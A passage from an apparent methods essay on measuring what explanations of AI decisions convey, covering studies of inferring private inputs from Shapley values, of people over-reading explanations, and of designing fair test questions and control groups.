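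If the model isn't linear, several inputs may have the same attribution. For example, a lender's model might subtract two points for any income below 35, so an attribution of −2 would fit an income of 34 as well as an income of 5.

### What an algorithm can recover

Most models in use are too complicated for this kind of algebra, but their explanations can still contain a lot of information about the inputs. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, tried to recover people's private data from Shapley values alone. In one of their scenarios, a loan platform gives a refused customer a report with the Shapley values but not the underlying data. The customer may share the report on social media, or the company may send it to a contractor for analysis, since neither considers it sensitive.

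They devised two attacks. In both, the attacker can submit inputs to the model and see the resulting Shapley values, but can't look inside the model:

- An attacker who has data on similar people submits those data, then trains a neural network to predict the inputs from the Shapley values. The network can then be applied to the customer's report.
- An attacker without such data submits random inputs. For each feature, the attacker finds the random inputs whose Shapley values are close to the customer's, and averages their feature values. If those values are too spread out, the attacker makes no estimate.

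Making no estimate is equivalent to answering "cannot tell". Luo and colleagues' "success rate" for the random-input attack is therefore a form of coverage, because it measures the share of values that the attacker estimates, whether or not the estimates are correct.

The attacks targeted neural networks and three other kinds of model, using explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM. With 100 submitted inputs, the trained network's estimates were off by 10% of a feature's range on average. The random-input attack was off by 14% on the values it estimated, and it estimated between 28% and 95% of them, depending on the dataset and the model.

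How good these errors are depends on what an attacker could achieve without the report. On a census dataset, the trained network had an average error of 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.193 for copying the values of a randomly chosen person. Always guessing the median would do at least as well as copying, but its error would still be at least half of 0.193, or about 0.097. The network's error was lower than that, so the Shapley values clearly helped. With LIME's scores, the error was 0.188, which may be no better than guessing the median. But Luo and colleagues designed their attacks for Shapley values, so this doesn't show that LIME's scores are safe.

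The attacks worked best on the features that a user-precision test would ask about. In an artificial dataset with three informative features and nine uninformative ones, the errors were 0.04 to 0.06 for the informative features and 0.12 to 0.13 for the rest. This fits the loan example, where the unused feature was the one nobody could recover. Models made of many decision trees were harder to attack than neural networks, probably for the same reason that a lender with a fixed penalty for low incomes reveals less about an applicant's income.

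No proof guarantees that such attacks will succeed. A revised version of the paper drops a theorem after an error was found in its proof, and relies instead on the observation that no two inputs in the experiments had the same Shapley values. For linear regression, however, Toma and Kikuchi showed that an attacker can recover the inputs without error from exact Shapley values, according to *SoK*, a review by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations.

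An algorithm's success shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that people can extract it. Luo and colleagues rounded each feature's Shapley values to five levels, which had little effect on the trained network. With 14 features, as in the census data, five levels still allow about six billion patterns, so almost every person's pattern is unique. A computer can learn which pattern belongs to which kind of person, but a reader would see only 14 coarse numbers.

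High recoverability helps an applicant check what the lender has on file, but it also exposes her information if a stranger gets hold of her report. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend treating explanation reports as sensitive data. In one study they review, Duddu and Boutet found that explanations helped an attacker infer people's race or sex even after those attributes had been removed from the model's data, because other features were correlated with them. The spatial structure of highlighted images can also help an attacker reconstruct the original picture.

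Hiding the inputs thoroughly tends to make an explanation uninformative. Luo and colleagues considered differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to conceal any individual's data. It would make different applicants' explanations nearly indistinguishable, so applicants would learn little about their own cases. Oksuz and colleagues found that no type of explanation was always the riskiest, so a lender has to assess the particular report it sends and who might see it.

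### What people read into an explanation

People also infer things that the explanation doesn't contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, an online study with 200 participants in the UK. Of these, 79% reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants read explanations of models that predicted a patient's risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). About half saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and the others saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that the explanations were accurate, so they could attribute mistakes to the reader.

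Everyone saw four types of explanation, each for a different patient and disease:

- Feature importance was a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- A decision surface was a chart of how one patient's prediction changes as two measurements vary.
- A counterfactual example was a sentence giving the glucose and BMI at which the patient's prediction would have been different.
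- Model architecture was the model itself, as an equation with a table of weights or as a tree diagram.

Participants saw two statements with each explanation and marked each one true, false or "cannot infer". One statement was about information that the explanation conveyed. The other was about something related that the explanation didn't specify, so the right answer was "cannot infer". In one counterfactual example, the statement that participants could judge was that lowering the patient's BMI to 29 would have been enough to change the result. This was false, because the explanation gave the smallest change that would work, and that included glucose as well as BMI. The statement they couldn't judge was that BMI and glucose were the most influential factors.

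| Explanation | Correct on conveyed information | Correct on unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual example | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

Xuan and colleagues give the exact share only for counterfactual examples, so the approximate figures are estimates from their regression coefficients. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" fewer than two times in eight, although it was the right answer four times in eight. If the same happens in a user-precision test, coverage will be high even for questions that the explanation can't answer.

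Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they over-read most. Participants rated the decision surface and feature importance as the easiest to understand, and these have the highest figures in the first column and the lowest in the second. But model architecture doesn't fit the pattern well, because it was the least understood of the four and people over-read it about as much as the two easy ones, with no statistically significant difference. The counterfactual examples are therefore the main evidence for the conclusion. The pattern also didn't hold for individuals, since participants who understood more of the conveyed information did about as well on the unspecified information as those who understood less.

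The first column also mixes stated and implied information. Participants could read the answer about the decision surface off the chart, but they had to reason from the words "smallest possible change" for the counterfactual statement about BMI. This difference may explain part of the gap between 85% and 53%.

What should count as over-reading is also open to question. One unspecified statement about feature importance was that increasing BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. The bar chart showed how much each measurement mattered but not in which direction. A participant who knew that a high BMI is a risk factor might well have marked the statement as true and been right about the model, but the study counted this as a mistake. A user-precision test would give credit for a correct value inferred with the help of background knowledge. It even relies on such knowledge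 in the loan trial, where people have to assume that the lender prefers high incomes.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 72.4 for conveyed information and 66.7 for unspecified information, a small drop compared with the fall in their accuracy. For feature importance and model architecture, participants who correctly chose "cannot infer" were significantly less confident than those who got the unspecified statement wrong. Dropping the least confident answers would therefore tend to remove correct "cannot infer" answers and keep wrong inferences, even though such filtering can be a sensible way to trade coverage for precision.

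### Where the extra beliefs come from

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One participant made the mistake about the minus sign, reasoning from a feature attribution that "those three features contributed negatively, so their values were low". A reader of the loan explanation could conclude in the same way that the applicant's debt was small.

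The participants read the profile of an applicant called Alex and then saw three explanations of his score, one at a time: a feature attribution, a counterfactual example, and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how his score would change as each feature varied. For each explanation they answered the same four questions, although none of the explanations gave enough information to answer all four. The questions were which features mattered most, whether a feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could do to reach a score of 50.

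When an explanation did contain the answer, people generally found it. When it didn't, they rarely noticed and made up a plausible rule for how the explanation worked:

- Four of the nine used the sign and size of an attribution to predict what would happen if the feature increased.
- Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual example were the most important ones for the original score.
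- All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape or steepness of its ICE curve, and assumed that the trends for Alex would also hold for other applicants.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, after a software engineering term for simplifications that work only when nobody needs the details they hide. A feature attribution hides details such as the baseline and the weights. People can tell which number is largest without these details, but they need them to work out whether Alex's values were high or low.

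Seeing more explanations didn't reliably help participants make correct inferences. When they saw all three side by side, they often stuck with the one they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. One participant inferred from an ICE curve that the number of loans had helped Alex, then took that feature's absence from the counterfactual example as further evidence. A chatbot that responded to questions by showing another suitable explanation also left many misunderstandings uncorrected, because it didn't point out what was wrong with the original inference.

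The researchers therefore built a second chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It uses a language model to identify what the user wants to know and compare it with a description of what the current explanation can and can't support. If the explanation can't support an answer, the chatbot explains why and then shows one that can. For example, if someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature is most important, the chatbot explains that the curve shows only how the score responds to changes in one feature, then shows a feature attribution.

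An online study with 316 participants compared the Navigator with a restricted version, which explained the limits but didn't offer another explanation, and with no chatbot at all. Participants in the chatbot groups practised on two applicants and had to ask at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. Six of these had "cannot tell from this explanation" as the right answer, and participants recognised this in the following shares of cases:

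| Support during practice | Feature attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Accuracy on the four answerable questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature attributions with the full Navigator, and by 13.4 percentage points for ICE curves. If the chatbots had simply taught people to say "cannot tell" more often, accuracy on these questions should have fallen. People evidently became better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

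The published overall accuracies for feature attributions don't quite match these figures. Without a chatbot, accuracies of 67.6% on four questions and 28.7% on six would give 44.3% overall, but Xuan and colleagues report 49.3%. The discrepancy is small compared with the effect of the Navigator.

A more important limitation is that the chatbot's descriptions included the misreadings from the interviews, and the final questions tested for the same ones. The study shows that people can learn an explanation's known limits and apply them to new cases, but not that they would spot a limit nobody had warned them about. The chatbot groups also spent over five minutes longer on the study than the group without one, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice.

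Neither this study nor the one with 200 participants was a user-precision test, because participants could see the data of the person in question. A study of the loan explanation could adapt the method by hiding the application and telling some participants that a negative number doesn't mean a low value. If those participants answered the debt question correctly more often than the others, the original problem would have been that people misread the number, not that they lacked information.

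## Constructing the questions

If a question is badly written, people who understood the explanation can get it wrong, and people who didn't can get it right. Most of the evidence on how to write these questions comes from experiments that asked people to identify something hidden, such as a missing input, a secret picture or a spot in a room.

### Filling in a missing input

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, used fill-in-the-blank questions to test how well people understood a program that acts on readings about its user's situation. Across two experiments, 211 people studied 24 examples of the program at work, then filled in the one missing value in each of 15 cases. The missing value was an input in ten cases and the output in five.

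Some participants saw only the inputs and outputs of the 24 examples. Others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. For the refused loan applicant, who has an income of 30 and a debt of 15, the four would look roughly like this:

- Why: "The model refused the loan because the income was below 40 and the debt was above 10."
- Why not: "The model did not grant the loan because the income was not at least 45."
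- How to: "To get the loan with this debt, the applicant needs an income of at least 45."
- What if: "With an income of 50, the model would grant the loan."

People who read "why" explanations understood the system better and trusted it more. "Why not" explanations led to weaker understanding, but people who read them still performed adequately.

The 15 cases mix two kinds of test. In ten, participants infer a missing input, and in the other five they predict a missing output, which is forward simulation. Someone who gets all five outputs right but only four of the ten inputs scores 60% overall and 40% on the inputs, so anyone who reuses this design should report the two scores separately. The raw scores are also hard to interpret because everyone got the questions in the same order and participants in the first experiment could use prior knowledge of the subject.

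A missing input can have many acceptable values. Suppose a participant is told that an applicant owes 15 and that the model refused the loan, and has to fill in the income. Any income below 45 would produce a refusal. If the actual income was 30, a participant who answers 12 is off by 18, even though 12 also fits. With only this information, the participant has no reason to choose 30 over 12, so requiring the actual value would be unfair. User-precision tests require the actual value because participants also have an explanation of the particular case, and the tests measure what that explanation conveyed.

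Accepting any value that fits turns the question into a test of what people know about the model, and the test can be very easy. In the loan example, an income of 0 fits every refusal, whatever the debt, so a participant who types 0 each time gets full marks just for knowing that lenders refuse poor applicants. A better question would offer incomes of 42, 47 and 55 for the applicant who owes 15, because only 42 leads to a refusal and people need a fairly exact idea of the model to see that.

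### Keeping the explanation in view

Lim and colleagues showed people explanations with the learning examples, then tested them without explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same arrangement for a model that classifies pictures of huskies and wolves. Participants saw explanations while learning how the model behaved, but not while predicting its decisions, because an explanation at that point might have revealed the class label.

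This worry doesn't apply to a user-precision test, in which participants already know the decision. The explanation is also their only source of facts about the applicant. If researchers remove it before asking the questions, they test memory as well as comprehension. A participant who remembers only that both numbers were negative can still say the applicant earned less than average, but not how much less.

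Removing the explanation during the test makes sense if real applicants would hear the reasons only once, over the phone. If they would get a letter, the explanation should stay on the screen, because they could reread the letter. Researchers can still remove other kinds of help, as Xuan and colleagues did in the credit card study described above, where they removed the chatbot for the test but kept the explanations.

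### Picking the hidden case from a set

Researchers can also show people several complete cases and ask which one the model received, rather than asking about one feature at a time. In *Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the player had to identify a secret picture by typing questions about it, such as how many people it showed. An AI system that could see the picture answered, sometimes wrongly. In the main experiment the player chose among five pictures, so random guessing would have won 20% of the games.

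Sixty-nine crowd workers played 1,469 games. One group never saw explanations, and the rest alternated between sessions with and without them. The explanations highlighted the parts of each picture that the system had relied on, gave the system's answers to five related questions, or did both.

| Explanation | Games won with it | Games the same workers won without it |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted regions | 66.7% | 64.9% |
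| Related questions and answers | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| All workers who saw explanations | 69.3% | 64.3% |

Ray and colleagues report an overall gain of 8.1 percentage points, comparing games with explanations to everyone's first session, including the first sessions of workers who never saw an explanation. The gain is 5.0 points when the comparison is to games that the same workers played without explanations. Highlighted regions alone made no statistically significant difference.

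In an earlier version with 20 pictures, players could give up points to see explanations. They won 47% of the games in which they used explanations at least once and 28% of the others. This gap is much larger, but the players who asked for explanations may simply have been trying harder.

The percentages depend heavily on which wrong pictures are used. Ray and colleagues chose ones that were similar to the secret picture, as measured by an image-recognition network. When they cut the number of pictures from 20 to five, they made the pictures more alike to keep the game about as hard. With five very different pictures, players might have won nearly every game with or without explanations.

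A loan version could show four applications and the attribution "income −2, debt −1, age 0", and ask which application it belongs to. The model would refuse all four of the applications below, so the decision alone doesn't rule any of them out. Each wrong one matches a particular mistake:

| Income | Debt | Likely reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | Correct |
| 30 | 5 | Read the minus sign next to "debt" as a small debt |
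| 40 | 15 | Took in the debt but not the income |
| 35 | 20 | Swapped the two numbers |

This format suits pictures and other inputs that are hard to break into separate features. It is less efficient for loan applications, because one choice among four gives researchers less information than separate answers about income and debt. It also lets participants learn what applicants usually look like, because they see four realistic applications.

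### Adjusting controls until they match

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, studied generative models, which here means programs that turn a few numbers into a picture or a curve. Participants saw a target and moved sliders, one for each number, until the model's output matched it closely enough. They could skip a target after trying for 30 seconds without success.

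The researchers knew in advance which models should be easy to understand. In one model, each number had a single clear meaning, such as the size or horizontal position of a shape. Another model, an autoencoder, learned its numbers during training, and each one affected several things at once. A good test of understanding should give higher scores for the clear model.

They compared the sliders with a task much closer to a user-precision question. Participants saw a finished picture and had to say whether one of the hidden numbers behind it was low, medium or high, using example pictures for each level. For each combination of task and type of output, 15 people worked with both models.

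| Task | Clear model | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders, shapes: targets reproduced | 75% | 15% |
| Sliders, curves: targets reproduced | 83% | 34% |
| Hidden number, shapes: correct answers | 75% | 61% |
| Hidden number, curves: correct answers | 65% | 81% |

The sliders separated the models clearly, but the hidden-number questions did not, and for curves they favoured the model that nobody understood. Neither difference on the hidden-number questions was statistically significant after correction for the study's 435 tests.

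Interviews with a few participants help explain this. They answered the hidden-number questions by finding the examples that looked most like the picture, which one called "blind trust" in "visual matching". The autoencoder's examples for "low" and "high" were sometimes so uniform that matching was trivial. With the clear model, matching was hard for features such as rotation, because a shape that has barely been turned looks the same as one turned almost a full circle. People could hardly tell "low" from "high" and did little better than chance.

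This shows that people can often name a hidden value correctly without understanding what it means, which is a serious concern for user-precision tests. But the failure came from particular flaws in the questions. If the researchers had worked out what a perfect reader could infer, they would have found that the rotation questions had no usable answer.

People who didn't understand the numbers could still use the sliders by trial and error, because the screen showed the percentage match between the output and the target. They moved one slider at a time and watched the percentage rise. This was slow, so they often ran out of time with the autoencoder.

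In a loan version, participants would move sliders for income, debt and age until the screen showed "income −2, debt −1, age 0". Through trial and error, everyone would reach an income of 30 and a debt of 15, and the age slider would have no effect. They would also learn how the model weighs income and debt, which refused applicants can't do from a letter. To measure what the explanation conveys by itself, researchers should therefore score the first slider positions participants choose, before the screen responds.

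### Pointing to a hidden position

A pointing task needs no answer options. Christie and Losey (2024), in *LIMIT*, asked people to find a missing phone on a map. Participants saw two bars whose colours depended on the phone's position, and clicked once where they thought the phone was. The score was the distance between the click and the phone.

The experiment compared two ways of choosing the colours. One used a random mixture of the phone's two coordinates. The other used LIMIT, an algorithm that learns signals people respond to differently when the hidden information differs, and which had already been trained on simulated people. Thirty-seven participants did nine rounds with each. They clicked closer to the phone with LIMIT's colours and found them more intuitive. The evidence that they clicked closer is fairly weak, because the difference only just reached statistical significance in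 an analysis that seems to treat every round as independent, although each person contributed several.

Christie and Losey also tested 11 people in person. These participants moved a robot arm or walked around a room, guided by sounds, lights or air-filled bags that pressed against their hands. The signals changed as they moved, so they could correct themselves, as people can when adjusting a slider. A single click doesn't allow correction, so it better measures what one fixed message conveys.

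For the loan, participants could click on a chart with income along one side and debt along the other. This avoids arbitrary band edges and shows the direction of each error, which is informative. Someone who thinks the minus sign next to "debt" means a small debt will click near an income of 30 and a debt of 5, on the wrong side of the average. But a click counts as an answer even from someone who has no idea, so the chart needs a "cannot tell" button. The researchers must also decide how large an error in debt counts as much as an error of a thousand in income.

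In the online experiment, participants saw the phone's true position after each round. Such feedback teaches participants how to interpret the explanations during the test. For example, a participant who learns that "income −2" meant an income of 30 thousand can work out that each point stands for 5 thousand and use this for every later applicant. If real readers will see only one explanation, researchers should give no feedback after the practice questions.

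### Flawed questions and how to repair them

Separate questions with a few options each remain the simplest format for a loan, and examiners have long experience with them. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002) checked 31 guidelines for writing such questions against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*. Most of the guidelines carry over to user-precision tests, but some change because these tests measure the explanation rather than the person answering.

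In the examples below, unless the text gives a different explanation, participants see the decision ("refused"), the attribution ("income −2, debt −1, age 0"), the average income (40) and the average debt (10). They also see a note that each point stands for a difference of 5 from the average. A careful reader who assumes that lenders prefer high incomes and low debts can work out that the applicant earns 30 and owes 15.

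**Bands should not give the answer away.**

- Flawed: "Which band was the applicant's income in? Below 20, 29 to 31, 40 to 60, above 60, cannot tell."
- Repaired: "Which band was the applicant's income in? Below 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 60, above 60, cannot tell."

The narrow band in the flawed version stands out, so a participant can guess that someone drew it around the true value. A summary of the classroom guidelines, *Haladyna (2002)*, lists a conspicuous correct choice among the clues that question writers should avoid. The safest approach is to use the same bands for every applicant and to set the edges so that each band holds about a quarter of the lender's applicants. If 60% of applicants fell into one band, someone who always picked it would be right 60% of the time.

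Ross and colleagues avoided borderline cases by using only values from narrow bands at the bottom, middle and top of the range, such as the 1st to 5th percentile for "low". Doing the same with income would make the questions less ambiguous, but it would leave out most applicants and probably make the explanation look better than it is.

**Wrong options should be believable.**

- Flawed: "How much did the applicant owe? 15, 900, −1, cannot tell."
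- Repaired: "How much did the applicant owe? 15, 5, 11, cannot tell."

A debt can't be −1, and a debt of 900 is absurd for someone with an income of 30, so participants can answer the flawed question correctly by elimination. In the repaired version, people who take the minus sign to mean a small debt will get 5, and those who forget that a point stands for 5 thousand and count it as one will get 11. The classroom guidelines recommend basing wrong options on students' typical errors. Researchers can collect such errors by interviewing a few people first, as Xuan and colleagues did.

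Examiners also revise their questions after use. *Trusting Your Test Results*, a guide to multiple-choice exams, suggests replacing wrong options that nobody picks and looking into those that people pick about as often as the right one. The first suggestion applies here too, as long as researchers follow it in a pilot study and not halfway through the real one. The second needs care because if half the participants wrongly answer 5, the explanation may well be misleading them, and replacing that option would hide an important finding. Researchers can check by asking the same question of people who can see the application. If they also choose 5, something is wrong with the question.

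**Some questions should be about irrelevant features.**

- Flawed: a set of questions about income and debt only.
- Repaired: the same set plus "How old was the applicant? Under 30, 30 to 50, over 50, cannot tell."

With the flawed set, participants can learn which features mattered from the questions alone. Including the age question removes this clue. The correct answer is "cannot tell", because an attribution of 0 is compatible with any age. Someone who answers "under 30" has inferred something the explanation doesn't support, even if the applicant is 25. Answers to this question don't count towards user precision, which covers only relevant features, so researchers should report them separately.

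"Cannot tell" should sometimes be the correct answer for relevant features too. Otherwise, participants may notice that it is correct only for features with a score of zero.

- Flawed: "Was the applicant's debt above 5? Yes, no, cannot tell", in a study where every question about a relevant feature has a definite answer.
- Repaired: the same question in a study that also asks "Was the applicant's debt above 20? Yes, no, cannot tell."

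The rule is enough to answer the question about 5 but not the one about 20. Xuan and colleagues recommend deliberately including unanswerable questions like the second. In their earlier study, they paired each statement that people could judge with one that they couldn't.

The proportion of unanswerable questions affects how to interpret the overall score. In the credit card study, "cannot tell from this explanation" was the right answer to six of the ten questions, so a participant who chose it every time would have scored 60%, more than either group without a chatbot scored overall. Xuan and colleagues avoided being misled because they also reported scores for the answerable and unanswerable questions separately.

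Coverage should also be calculated separately for the questions that the explanation settles and those it doesn't. If an explanation settles 60 questions out of 100, a perfect reader answers only those 60, and their overall coverage of 0.60 looks mediocre. Calculated separately, their coverage is 1 on the settled questions and 0 on the others, which are the ideal scores. Participants should know that "cannot tell" is sometimes the right answer, but not how often.

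**Questions should not repeat the explanation's words.** Take the free-text explanation "the applicant earns too little to carry this much debt".

- Flawed: "Did the applicant earn too little for this much debt? Yes, no, cannot tell."
- Repaired: "Was the applicant's income below 40? Yes, no, cannot tell."

Anyone can answer the flawed question by matching its words to those in the explanation. The classroom guidelines warn of the same problem with answer options that repeat words from the question. The repaired question tests whether people take the sentence to mean that she is a low earner. The correct answer is "cannot tell", because the sentence can also be true of a high earner.

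They also advise against negative phrasing. This is especially important when the explanation contains minus signs. If someone sees "debt −1" and gets "Was the debt not above average?" wrong, the mistake may come from the "not" or from the minus sign.

### Practice and comprehension checks

People can fail a question because they don't know how to use the answer form. In one of Ross and colleagues' experiments, some models had buttons as well as sliders, but the practice questions had only sliders. Several participants never touched the buttons, apparently because they didn't realise they could. Practice should therefore include every kind of control and answer, including "cannot tell".

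It should not teach people to read the explanation, unless real readers will get the same lesson.

- Flawed: "An explanation shows 'debt −1'. Was the debt above or below average?", with the right answer shown afterwards.
- Repaired: "An applicant's file gives an income of 52. Which band is that in?" and "The file doesn't mention savings. How much did the applicant have in savings?"

The flawed practice question corrects people's misreading of the minus sign before the test can detect it. The repaired practice questions teach people only how to use bands and when to choose "cannot tell".

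Checks that decide whose answers count need the same care. Christie and Losey asked three questions about the instructions, and only one of 38 people failed them or didn't finish. Xuan and colleagues used two attention checks and kept 316 of 320 participants. Such checks remove people who weren't paying attention, but a check on the meaning of "debt −1" would remove the people whom the explanation misleads, raising the explanation's score.

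Ross and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows how large this effect can be. They kept only people who had reproduced at least one of seven targets. That was 42% of participants for the hardest model, an autoencoder with ten sliders, and 88% for an easier model. These participants reproduced 35% of the targets with the hard model and 71% with the easier one. If everyone excluded had reproduced none, the averages for all participants would have been about 15% and 62%, so the filter would have more than doubled the hard model's score. Ross and colleagues excluded people because some had missed the buttons and others had given up, but people who give up because a model is incomprehensible should count in its score.

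### Fixing the questions before anyone sees the explanations

A question writer who has read an explanation tends to ask about the things it mentions. Suppose a study compares the attribution "income −2, debt −1, age 0" with the counterfactual example "the model would grant the loan at an income of 45". A writer who has just read the counterfactual example might ask whether the income was below 45. Participants who see that example can copy the answer, while those who see the attribution have to calculate it. A writer who has just read the attribution might ask about the debt, which the counterfactual example never mentions. Either explanation could therefore score higher, depending on which one the writer had in mind.

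Seeing the explanations also affects which cases researchers choose. They may replace an applicant whose explanation looks strange with one whose explanation is tidier, even though readers are probably most likely to misunderstand the strange explanations.

The remedy is a procedure that produces the questions from the applicants' files alone:

1. Draw the applicants at random from the lender's files.
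2. Write one question for each input feature, using the same template for every applicant.
3. Take the band edges from the whole pool of applicants.
4. Calculate any wrong options with a formula, such as the value equally far from the average on the other side. For a debt of 15, this gives 5.
5. Save the questions, and only then generate the explanations.
6. Work out for each explanation which questions a perfect reader could answer, and mark "cannot tell" as the right answer to the rest.

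The researchers need to know what type of explanation they will test so they can anticipate typical errors, but they shouldn't have seen the explanations for these applicants. If the last step shows that the explanations determine the answer to almost every question, the researchers can add features or use narrower bands, but they should do so for all applicants and explanations at once.

Parts of this procedure are already common. Ray and colleagues drew their secret pictures at random from a pool of 1,500 and used a similarity measure to choose the wrong ones. Christie and Losey used the same nine phone positions for both sets of colours, so neither set had easier positions.

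A fixed procedure can still produce bad questions. Ross and colleagues used an automatic rule that worked well for features such as size, but it produced rotation questions in which "low" and "high" were indistinguishable. Researchers can deal with this by writing down in advance which questions they will drop, such as any where the applicant's income is within 1 of a band edge, and applying that rule to every explanation they compare. If they decide after seeing the answers, they can usually find a reason to drop the questions on which their preferred explanation did badly.

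## Separating what the explanation tells from what people could guess

People can often answer a well-written question without the explanation. If participants put 84% of refused applicants in the right income band, they may have learned a great deal from the explanation or nothing at all, depending on how many they would have got right without it.

Suppose a study uses three bands, "low", "middle" and "high", each holding a third of all applicants. The lender refuses 90% of applicants in the low band, 45% in the middle band and 15% in the high band. Refused applicants are then 60% low, 30% middle and 10% high. A participant who sees only "refused" and always answers "low" is right 60% of the time, even though the bands are equally common among all applicants.

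Participants don't need to know those percentages to guess well, since "refused" by itself suggests a low income. Other details on the screen can help too. If the test shows that a refused applicant owes only 5, which counts in her favour, her income must have been the reason for the refusal.

### Gain over control

To find out what the explanation adds, researchers give a control group the same questions about the same applicants, with everything on the screen except the explanation. Then:

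gain over control = (score with explanation − control score) ÷ (1 − control score)

If the control group always answers "low", it scores 0.60. An explanation that brings the score to 0.84 has a gain of:

(0.84 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.60

The explanation has closed 60% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. Now suppose the researchers move the band edges so that each band holds a third of the refused applicants. Always giving the same answer then scores only 0.33, and a score of 0.84 means a gain of 0.76. The table shows how much the same raw score can vary in meaning:

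| Refused applicants in the commonest band | Control score | Gain from a raw score of 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 84% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.60 |

In the last row, people would have done better to ignore the explanation.

Researchers have to measure the control score because formulas rarely match how people guess. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asked which copy would produce the stronger response in one small part of an image-recognition network. Some participants also saw computer-generated pictures of what this part responds to.

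Random guessing would score 50% on this task, but the control group, who didn't see the pictures, scored 60%. Choosing the copy that shows more of the main object would have scored 63%. People with the pictures scored 67%, which is a gain of 0.34 over random guessing but only 0.18 over the control group. Some of that 0.18 may have come from extra training, because participants who saw pictures had to repeat the practice trials until they got them all right, and the control group didn't.

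The "cannot tell" option complicates the comparison. Suppose the control group answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 18 right, while the group with the explanation answers 90 and gets 81 right. Both have a user precision of 0.90, so the gain in precision is zero, although the explanation led to 63 more correct answers. To address this, researchers can also ask everyone who chooses "cannot tell" for a best guess and record it separately. If half of these guesses are right, the total numbers of correct answers rise to 58 and 86, and the gain is 0.67.

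Some researchers divide one score by the other instead. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, had 1,150 people learn to predict the decisions of image classifiers. They divided the accuracy of people who had studied explanations by the accuracy of people who hadn't. In the first round of tests, the best type of explanation for a husky-or-wolf classifier raised accuracy from 55.7% to 77.6%, a ratio of 1.39. For a classifier of leaves, the best type raised it from 70.1% to 83.2%, a ratio of 1.19. The gains over control are nearly the same, at 0.49 and 0.44, but the ratios make explanations look about twice as helpful for the husky-or-wolf classifier. The ratio for leaves could not have exceeded 1.43, because the control group was already at 70.1%.

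### Knowledge that participants bring with them

Prior knowledge can hide differences between explanations. In the first of Lim and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank experiments, the program used readings such as heart rate to judge whether someone was exercising. Participants already knew what exercise does to the body, so they could fill in blanks without learning anything from the explanations. The second experiment used a program whose inputs and outputs had no everyday meaning, so participants had to rely on what the study showed them.

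An abstract domain also removes knowledge that real readers would use. If the loan study called its features A and B, people would have no reason to assume that the lender prefers high values of A, so an explanation that works well for real applicants could fail the test.

Researchers can also keep the real subject matter and choose cases in which prior knowledge doesn't help. Colin and colleagues expected people to recognise huskies and wolves, so they made sure the classifier was wrong about half of the animals they showed. Anyone who just named the animal would predict the classifier's answer correctly only half the time.

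In the loan example, researchers would pick equal numbers of refused applicants from each income band. One applicant might earn 70 and owe 45, giving a score of −1 and the attribution "income +6, debt −7, age 0". A participant can get her income right by understanding the +6, but not by assuming that refused applicants are poor. Participants' overall test score no longer reflects the lender's usual mix of refused applicants, but researchers can correct for this by weighting each band's result by how common that band is among refused applicants.

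Researchers can also ask people what they already know. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asked participants how familiar they were with each claim. They answered "unfamiliar" 58% of the time, and they relied more on their own knowledge when they had some, although this didn't appear to affect the main results. Such ratings are useful alongside a control group but can't replace one, because people may not notice how much they have inferred from the word "refused".

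### What the control group should see

A control group that sees only the decision shows how much the explanation helps in total, but not why it helps. People might do better because they understood the explanation, or just because they tried harder when there was more to read. Other control conditions can distinguish between such possibilities:

| Control condition | What the group sees in the loan study | What a gain over this group suggests |
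|---|---|---|
| Decision only | "Refused" | The explanation helps in some way |
| Examples only | "Refused", and ten other applications with their decisions | The explanation tells people more than past cases do |
| Random explanation | "Refused", and an attribution with random numbers | The actual numbers help |
| Empty explanation | "Refused because the application did not meet our criteria" | People need a real reason to do this well |

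*Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) used an examples-only condition as its baseline. The researchers trained an image classifier to distinguish two invented animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ mainly in the position of their legs. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier: leg position, body colour, background, block shape and posture. A user-precision test would instead ask for the attributes' values. Because the researchers generated the animals themselves, they could measure how much each attribute mattered, and they knew that no participant had prior experience with the animals.

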